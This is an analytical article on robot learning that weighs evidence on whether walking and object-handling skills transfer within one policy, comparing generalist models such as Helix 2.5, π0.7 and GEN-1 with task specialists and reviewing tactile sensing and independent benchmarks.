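A single low-level controller can cover a wide range of movements. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*, one policy called BFM-Zero lets a humanoid recover from pushes, practice boxing, dribble a ball and dance. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses one low-level policy for walking and reaching on Solo12, a four-legged robot that reaches with its front right foot. The task only requires the foot to reach a point in space, so it doesn't test whether the robot can handle an object.

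*Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy For Whole-body Manipulation and Locomotion Skills* (2025) describes one policy trained to control the legs and arm of a four-legged robot. With a reward for whole-body coordination, the arm's workspace grew by 34 percent compared with other methods, while the score for walking at the requested speed fell by at most 3 percent.

*SEEC* (2025) tested the effect of replacing a robot's walking controller. An arm policy trained together with one controller had to keep the hand steady while the robot walked with a different one. Unwanted hand acceleration rose by 57 to 60 percent, apparently because the policy had learned to compensate for only one way of walking. SEEC's own method, designed to depend less on the walking controller, still got 22 to 34 percent worse.

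Training the layers together doesn't always make the robot succeed more often. In *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), fine-tuning raised success on combined walking and handling tasks from 50–70 percent to more than 90 percent. Optimizing the lower controller as well made the movements smoother and more accurate but didn't raise success further, perhaps because there was little room for improvement.

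A walking policy may also be a poor foundation for handling objects. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) compared three ways to train a four-legged robot to push objects to a goal. A whole-body policy trained specifically for pushing succeeded more often than either a policy built on a fixed walking controller or a policy that learned to walk to the object and push it.

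### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5, a successor to Helix 02, on chores that require both walking and handling. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid put away toys, fold towels and make beds. The main comparison was between a model pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday work, and the same model without that pretraining. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a detailed account in Korean, gives the results from Figure's chart:

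| Chore | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Putting away 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the total without pretraining as 9 percent. A trial counted as a failure if the robot left out even one toy, ran out of time or needed a person to step in for safety.

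The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had fine-tuned the model on recordings of each chore from other places, using a separate copy for each chore. The results therefore show that one pretrained model can be a good starting point for three chores, but not that one fine-tuned network can do all three.

The pretraining data probably also included the chores, though no test chore made up more than 1.90 percent of it, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026). Figure's *Introducing Index* gives making beds and folding laundry as examples of what people record. It reports uploads of 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day, so even 1.9 percent of one day's uploads would be about 820 hours before the company filters out unsuitable videos.

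The difference between 35 and 237 successes is far too large to be chance, but it could have several causes. The model without pretraining started from random weights and had to learn vision from the chore recordings alone, while Helix 02 started from a network already trained on images and text. Starting the comparison model from a similar network would show how much of the gain came from human behavior and how much from better vision.

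The results also don't separate walking from handling objects. A robot fails if it stands too far from the bed or drops the blanket. Human video could have improved the robot's route around the bed, its grip on the blanket or both, without either skill helping the other.

Figure also pretrained models on four amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. The error in predicting the robot's next action fell with each doubling. Extrapolating from the three smaller runs gave the error of the largest to within 0.54 percent of the total change. This trend is impressively regular, but it doesn't show whether the robot completes more chores.

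新浪科技's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports two objections from competitors. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time and said that useful work needs reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, said the numbers prove that imitation learning doesn't generalize, because a system that generalizes should work in a new place every time.

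Zhao is right that a household could hardly rely on this robot. But Ensslen's definition combines generalization with reliability, and a robot that succeeds 56 percent of the time in both familiar and new homes generalizes well but is unreliable. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, succeeded as often in unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did at its own training site. The comparison is indirect because the models differ, but it suggests that unfamiliar homes may not have caused most of the failures.

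### Tests of transfer between moving and handling

Some experiments have measured transfer between moving around and handling objects, but "moving around" can mean either navigation or leg control. Navigation is choosing where the body should go, such as around a table and through a door. Leg control is moving the joints so that the body gets there without falling. A wheeled robot needs only navigation. Figure's *Project Go-Big*, for example, concerns navigation. Its humanoids learned to find their way through cluttered spaces from human video alone, but the network learned to output target speeds, not to move the legs.

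Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, tested transfer between navigation and manipulation. They trained one policy on 18 datasets from robot arms, mobile robots and cars, with a training mix of half navigation data and half manipulation data. The policy receives a picture of the goal and moves toward it. Its success rate at manipulation was 20 percent higher than that of a policy trained only on manipulation data. At navigation, it did 5 to 7 percent better than a navigation-only policy on four robots.

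The researchers attribute this to how similar the two tasks look to a camera. When an arm with a camera on its wrist moves left, the image shifts much as it does when a mobile robot with a forward-facing camera moves left. They strengthened this similarity by matching the directions of movement across datasets. For instance, driving forward corresponded to lowering the gripper, because the wrist camera pointed down. They also found that navigation data helped the network judge the distance to the goal in new manipulation scenes.

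This is real transfer between different kinds of robot, but it can't have involved gripping. An arm command had seven numbers, and the navigation data supplied only two, both for changes in position. The numbers for rotating the gripper and for opening or closing it were always zero in that data. Navigation didn't involve leg control either, because the policy produced waypoints even for legged robots. The shared skill was probably moving a camera toward a goal.

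CrossFormer, another 2024 model, used one network to control arms and wheeled robots as well as the leg joints of a four-legged robot, with separate output stages for different kinds of action. *The One RING* (2024) reports that CrossFormer was trained on 900,000 recordings covering both navigation and manipulation. It performed about as well as policies trained for each kind of robot, which is good evidence that one model can handle both walking and manipulation. But training on the other robots gave it no clear advantage over those specialists, so the result is not evidence for a single competence.

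A more recent experiment, *WholeBodyVLA* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing this. The researchers trained a humanoid to pack a bag, load a box onto a cart and push a heavy cart. Each task began with a step that was mostly grasping, followed by one that was mostly walking, turning or squatting. They compared versions of the model that had different pretraining but were fine-tuned on the same teleoperated demonstrations. One had no pretraining, another learned from recordings of robots handling objects, and a third learned from those recordings and from video of people walking up to objects.

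Adding up the published counts for the three tasks gives:

| Pretraining | Grasping step | Walking step, after a successful grasp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 of 75 (52%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| Handling | 61 of 75 (81%) | 32 of 61 (52%) |
| Handling and walking | 65 of 75 (87%) | 52 of 65 (80%) |

Each kind of data mainly helped with its own kind of step. Handling data greatly improved grasping but made almost no difference to the walking steps once the robot had hold of the object. Walking video greatly improved the walking steps. It may also have improved grasping slightly, but with 75 attempts each, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of 17.

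The steps don't separate hands and legs perfectly, since one grasp required squatting and the robot had to keep hold of objects as it moved. The experiment also didn't test leg control, because the main network chose commands such as moving forward or turning, and a separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, moved the legs. When the researchers replaced that controller with a more conventional one, successful grasping steps fell only from 65 to 62, while successful walking steps fell from 52 to 19.

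The humanoid's results look less favorable to transfer than those of Yang, Glossop and colleagues, and the camera's position may be one reason. Jiang and colleagues used separate models to turn video of handling and video of walking into codes for movements. When they used one shared model instead, overall success fell from 78 to 66 percent. They explain that the camera barely moves in the handling videos, so most changes in the image come from the arms, while in the walking videos the camera's movement shifts the whole scene. A shared model may therefore encode a step forward as an arm movement. A camera on the wrist avoids this problem because it moves whenever the arm does.

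There is some evidence that leg control learned in one task helps with another, though the benefit is still in how the robot controls its legs. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) reports that learning to walk and handle objects at the same time often produces unstable walking. The researchers first trained a robot to walk on rough ground, then had only its legs imitate that style of walking while it learned to push a cart. This produced stable cart pushing in two simulators.

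### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured whether training a robot to control its legs also makes it better with its hands. Such an experiment would need a network that directly controls both the legs and the hands, without a separate balance controller. Researchers would train one copy on a fixed set of hand data and another on the same hand data plus a large amount of walking data, then compare how well the two copies handle objects. To test the reverse, they would keep the leg data fixed, add hand data and measure walking.

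A stand should hold the robot's trunk still during the hand tests. Otherwise, the walking data could improve the robot's balance, which would steady its hands and look like a gain in manipulation. Better vision could also look like such a gain, but researchers can rule that out by using simulated walking data with no camera images. A third copy should train on scrambled walking data, with each action paired with the wrong sensor readings, because pretraining on meaningless sequences has improved simulated walking and running.

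The argument from contact mechanics also leads to a more specific prediction. Suppose one set of walking data covers floors from rough concrete to ice, and another of the same size covers only floors with good grip. If networks learn something general about friction, training on the varied floors should improve object handling more, especially with slippery objects.

*LocoManiLab* (2026) may already offer a suitable setting. It compares twelve policies on humanoid tasks that combine walking and handling objects, and also tests different controllers and sources of data. But it trained each configuration only once. This experiment would need several training runs per configuration to distinguish a small gain from chance, and tests that score the hands and legs separately.

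Transfer from walking to handling objects would be more useful in practice than the reverse. A humanoid can already learn basic walking from about 15 minutes of simulated training, so data on handling objects could save little time. Demonstrations of handling objects are slow and expensive to record, so even a modest benefit from walking data, which simulators produce easily, would be worth having.

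## When skills interfere, and what specialists still add

Adding walking data to the training of a policy for robot hands could make it worse at controlling them. Researchers call this negative transfer, and Gato's weak results at Atari games may be an example. Whether such a loss is evidence against physical intelligence being a single capability depends on its cause. If folding and walking need the same weights to take different values, the two skills compete. But if the recordings don't show which of two situations the policy is in, better labels could fix the problem.

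### Conflicting gradients

During training, each task has a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve that task fastest. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, which means that they point more than 90 degrees apart. Suppose a network has only two weights, and that its two tasks have the gradients

$$g_1 = (1, 0), \qquad g_2 = (-3, 1)$$

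Their dot product is $1 \times (-3) + 0 \times 1 = -3$, so they conflict. A network that trains equally on both tasks moves its weights along the average of the two, $\bar g = (-1, 0.5)$. For a small step, each task's performance changes in proportion to the dot product of its own gradient with that step:

$$g_1 \cdot \bar g = -1, \qquad g_2 \cdot \bar g = 3.5$$

The second task improves and the first gets worse.

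The conflict alone doesn't cause this. If the second gradient were (−0.6, 0.8), the dot product would still be negative, but the average would be (0.2, 0.4), and a step in that direction would improve both tasks equally. In general, a step along the average harms the first task only if

$$-\,g_1 \cdot g_2 > \|g_1\|^2$$

This requires the second gradient to be longer than the first, so a task is most at risk when it shares a network with a task whose gradient is much longer. Engineers can give the task with the shorter gradient more influence, or use gradient surgery, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. In the first example, surgery leaves (0.1, 0.3) and (0, 1). A step along their average improves both tasks, though the first only slightly.

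Conflicting gradients at one moment in training are weak evidence that two skills are incompatible, since even two recordings of the same shirt can produce them. A network with billions of weights can also change in many ways, some of which may help both tasks. A performance loss that persisted however large the network became would be stronger evidence. Gato's performance loss on Atari doesn't meet that standard because Gato was small, with about a quarter of π0.7's parameters.

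### When the data leaves out the context

Demonstrations can also be ambiguous. Suppose half of a company's operators fold a shirt's sleeves first, while the other half start by folding the whole shirt in two. Both methods work, but the policy can't tell from a flat shirt which one to use. Flow matching lets it choose one method instead of averaging them. However, the policy makes a new plan two or three times a second, so it could start with one method and switch to the other.

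Careless recordings cause a similar problem. A policy that learns by copying reproduces the mixture of behavior in its data:

$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_c p(c \mid o)\, p(a \mid o, c)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ is what the policy observes, and $c$ is something it can't observe, such as how careful the operator was. Suppose careful operators drop the cloth in 5 percent of folds and hurried ones in 40 percent. A policy that faithfully copied only the careful operators would drop it 5 percent of the time. If it copied everyone, and 70 percent of the recordings came from hurried operators, it would drop the cloth 29.5 percent of the time despite having more data. Labels like those in π0.7's prompts let the policy learn $p(a \mid o, c)$ instead, so it can fold carefully on request.

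Ai and colleagues tested this with recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts. They rated the recordings by speed and fold quality, then made four training sets: the top 30, 50, and 80 percent, and the full set. They trained two versions of π0.7 from scratch on each set, one with labels for qualities such as speed and one without. Adding data could make the model worse without labels, but with them it kept improving up to the full set, even though the average quality of the recordings fell at each stage.

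The four sets differed in their laundry recordings, so competition between laundry and some other skill is unlikely to explain the loss. Some of what looks like interference between skills may therefore come from missing context, such as quality labels that help a policy ignore sloppy folds. But this doesn't explain every case, because a network can also be too small for all its tasks, and labels wouldn't fix that.

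A policy can also lack context because it doesn't remember what it has done. A closed fridge looks the same before and after a robot has put the milk away. Robot Learning Collective, which won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated homes, lists this among the main difficulties. The demonstrations also showed only successes, so they contained no examples of recovering from failure.

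*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the runner-up in the 2026 competition, whose design addresses both missing context and possible conflict. The policy uses its history and an estimate of its progress to tell similar-looking moments apart. The team also separated tasks that start in similar scenes but continue differently. It then trained separate adapters, small sets of extra weights, for picking, placing, opening and closing. Each adapter learned from many tasks, so practice at picking up a shoe could help with picking up a cup, while practice at opening a door changed different weights. The design assumes that skill transfers within each type of movement and that the types are better kept apart. The second-place result suggests that this approach works, but it doesn't show that the separation was necessary.

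### One network against its specialists

If skills interfere badly, a network trained on all of them should do worse than a specialist trained on one. Physical Intelligence had already made specialists by using reinforcement learning to give its earlier model, π0.6, extra training on single tasks. Ai and colleagues compared these with a single π0.7 model, which had no extra training for any task. The tests were folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a wider range of laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

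π0.7 roughly matched the specialists on all of them. It also completed more successful attempts per hour at box building and the harder laundry test. On six other tasks, including slicing a zucchini and driving through a door, it came close to specialists that had learned from demonstrations. This supports the one-model claim much better than the Toyota Research Institute's results did.

But the comparison favors π0.7 in two ways. It is newer than the model the specialists were built from, and a specialist built from π0.7 might beat it. The training data for π0.7 also included recordings of the reinforcement-learning specialists as they practiced, so it could learn by copying them.

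To measure how much such recordings helped, the researchers trained another version without any data from robots running on their own during evaluations. It did significantly worse than the full π0.7 on all four tests, especially in successes per hour. A version without the labels also did significantly worse on all four, which suggests that π0.7 needed the labels to make good use of recordings of varied quality.

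The researchers compared the version without robot runs with the full π0.7, not with the specialists, and the missing data included ordinary evaluations and failures as well as the specialists' runs. The result therefore doesn't show how far a generalist would fall short without specialists to copy. A single network can hold the skills of several specialists, but some of π0.7's speed and reliability probably comes from specialists that had first practiced one task at a time.

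A less favorable comparison for a single model comes from a team in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the team's own results on the competition's public test set, with 1,000 attempts for each setup:

| Setup | Complete success | Score with partial credit | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 27.2% | 0.46 | 70 of 100 |
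| Several models | 40.6% | 0.60 | 80 of 100 |
| Complete system | 45.4% | 0.64 | 88 of 100 |

The 13-point gain from using several models is too large to be chance, and interference within the single model could explain it. But the gain could also come from the models having more weights in total, and possibly more training. If the team used the public test set to decide which model should do which task, that would also inflate the result. A fairer test would compare the models with one network of the same total size and training.

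### GEN-1 and the last few percent

Generalist AI's *GEN-1* (April 2026) describes a model that reached very high reliability with about an hour of robot data per task. Its pretraining data consisted of more than half a million hours of people's physical activity, recorded with wearable devices, and included no robots. The model therefore had to learn the robot's body and the task from the same hour of data. The company compared it with the earlier GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

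| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The gap between the first two columns is good evidence that pretraining helps. The gap between GEN-0 and GEN-1 could have several causes, because GEN-1 had more pretraining as well as other improvements, such as reinforcement learning and human guidance. The company says that not every task it tried reached 99 percent.

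Even a 99 percent success rate is too low for some jobs. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so at that rate a robot that folded continuously would fail about once every 20 minutes. The company also reports that the robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without anyone stepping in. If all those attempts succeeded, and each had the same chance of failure, that chance was probably below 0.17 percent. However, the company may have chosen a favorable run to publish, and some attempts may have failed even though no one stepped in.

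These results fit a pattern in which shared skill helps a model handle a wider range of tasks, while practice on a particular task makes it more reliable at that task. π0.7 on unseen tasks and GEN-1.5 after five minutes of data both succeeded less often than GEN-1 did after an hour of data. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but none of these results suggests that broad pretraining alone is enough for factory work.

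Breadth and reliability still both depend on pretraining. Without it, the average success rate on GEN-1's three comparison tasks was only 19 percent. Pretraining seems to greatly reduce the effort needed to make a robot reliable, though developers still have to work on each task separately. That effort varies widely. In Physical Intelligence's peanut-butter and sock-turning trials, robots succeeded only about half the time, with up to nine hours of data for most tasks.

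Some of the task-specific work has little to do with physical skill. Generalist AI points out that customers define success differently. Its pretrained models sometimes shake a bag to settle an object inside or reach for something that is falling. One customer might welcome this, while another might worry about breakage. A robot with perfect control of its hands would still have to learn how a particular factory wants its phones packed.

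### Does dexterity need touch?

A generalist could also be unreliable because its training data lacks something that many tasks require. In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that this missing ingredient is touch. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, criticizes companies such as Figure and Tesla for trying to teach hand skills mainly with video. The argument has four main premises:

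1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
2. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to capture and prepare the data.
3. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and replaying touch.
4. Video of hands leaves out the touch information that a robot would need.

Brooks concludes that robots trained this way won't become dexterous, and expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

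Strong evidence supports the first premise. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. She still lit the match, using her eyes and the remaining feeling in her muscles and the rest of her hands.

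Brooks supports the second premise with three past successes. Speech recognition systems, for instance, usually divide sound into short frames and frequency bands before learning begins, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Brooks also cites convolutional networks, whose built-in structure lets them recognize a cat anywhere in a picture. Newer image networks learn much of that structure from data, so learning may need less preparation than these examples suggest. But it still needs a signal that contains the relevant information, which is the more important part of the argument.

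Few people dispute that touch technology is far behind cameras. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, agrees with the third premise in the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. But the gap may be narrowing. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove. The person moves the robot's fingers while touch sensors on those fingers record each contact, so the data pairs human movements with touch.

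The fourth premise has faced the most direct challenge. Holson had proposed 15 everyday tasks for humanoids, and Brooks cited them as examples of what robots could not do. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of them without force sensors. Holson had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. The robots have cameras on their wrists, and Holson thinks they judge force by "seeing how everything smushes". According to Physical Intelligence, its robots failed two of the hardest tasks because of their gripper, not because they lacked force sensors. The gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

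A simple spring shows when this should work. If a fingertip pad has stiffness $k$ and gets compressed by a distance $x$, the force is

$$F = kx$$

Suppose the camera can detect compression of 0.2 millimeters. With a soft pad that takes 1 newton to compress by a millimeter, the policy could estimate force to within about 0.2 newtons, which is precise enough to hold an egg. If the contact were 100 times stiffer, like metal against metal, the same 0.2 millimeters would mean an error of 20 newtons. A robot should therefore be able to estimate force well from camera images when it handles bread or cloth, but poorly when it handles hard parts, unless something soft in the gripper compresses. Cameras also can't help a robot feel for keys in a pocket.

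Roboticists interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) largely share this mixed view. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, was surprised by how far robots could get by controlling position alone, but thinks even an internet-sized collection of position-only data probably wouldn't be enough. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, doesn't think every useful task needs force control, but does think a useful autonomous humanoid will need it. Kuindersma also says video and human demonstrations lack many of the necessary signals.

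A robot can sense force without artificial skin, because some modern motors convert current into force predictably enough to serve as force sensors. Agrawal also points out that a robot can avoid many force problems by moving slowly, much as a careful driver could push a chair into place with a car. This may be one reason robots often handle objects so slowly, and it would mean that robots without touch sensors succeed partly by giving up speed.

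Another reply to Brooks is that people can already do a great deal by teleoperating existing robots. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake considers the hardware "incredibly capable" when a human brain controls it. Teleoperators usually get little or no touch feedback, so a task they can do reliably doesn't strictly require it. But they have spent their lives feeling how objects respond, and can use that experience to interpret what they see. A policy trained only on video would have to learn how objects respond to contact without any touch data.

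Brooks also objects that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Most policies map the current sensor readings to an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Newer systems have moved partway toward this. π0.7, for instance, can follow a plan from its high-level policy but doesn't use touch to adjust it.

The argument now looks too strong about what robots can do at all, but it may be right about what they can do reliably. Physical Intelligence's success rate on Holson's tasks is low enough that touch could still raise it a lot. Figure has since put touch sensors in the fingertips of the robot that runs Helix 02. A good test would be to train two copies of such a policy on the same demonstrations, one with the fingertip readings and one without, and compare them on soft objects, hard objects and objects the cameras can't see.

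### Tests run by outsiders

Most of the success rates for π0.7 and GEN-1 come from the companies that built them. Independent tests could show whether generalist policies do as well on tasks their developers didn't choose.

*RoboArena* (2025) describes a system in which evaluators at different institutions run two policies on a real robot arm and judge which did better. The evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, which makes it hard for a developer to prepare for the test. The system combines their judgments into a ranking, but a ranking doesn't show how often the best policy succeeds. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a 2026 overview, reports that some teams that volunteered as evaluators often didn't complete their assigned comparisons. RoboArena now marks entries with few evaluations. The overview finds no policy that clearly leads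 across the leaderboards, and notes that most of RoboArena's tasks involve picking things up and putting them down.

NVIDIA runs RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, and does publish success rates. Policies that rank highly there also tend to rank highly in RoboArena. As of early December 2026, the results included:

| System | Type | All tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 79.1% |
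| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 7.2% | 0% |

RoboLab is only partly independent, because NVIDIA also enters its own models, though it has published poor results for one of them, GR00T N1.6. It is unclear how much each system had been trained on similar tasks, and neither π0.7 nor GEN-1 is on the list. The VLAs' scores are well below the 60 to 80 percent that Ai and colleagues report for π0.7 on unseen tasks, but the models and tasks are different.

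The leading system is a language-model agent, and its lead over the best VLA is larger on complex tasks than on the full set. Much of what RoboLab measures, such as counting objects and understanding which one an instruction refers to, may depend more on reasoning than on physical skill. GPT-6 Astra's results with unfamiliar tools are consistent with this. A system could therefore do very well on a benchmark like this without learning much that would help it fold a shirt.

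The BEHAVIOR Challenge requires longer sequences of work. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* sets 100 complete household tasks in simulated homes. The tasks involve moving between rooms, using two arms, and performing actions such as pouring, wiping and slicing. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* shows that the 2025 winner completed 12.4 percent of its attempts on a hidden test set. The 2026 team's own records show 45.4 percent, which suggests rapid progress, but that figure comes from the public set. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes another entry, reports that the 2026 competition also had twice as many tasks and a stricter time limit.

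Each BEHAVIOR task comes with 200 demonstrations, so these scores measure how well policies perform long tasks they were trained on, with objects in new arrangements. The organizers could use the competition to test performance on unfamiliar tasks by withholding all the demonstrations for, say, 20 of the 100. Comparing the scores on those 20 with the scores of policies trained on them would show how much a robot's success still depends on data from the task itself.
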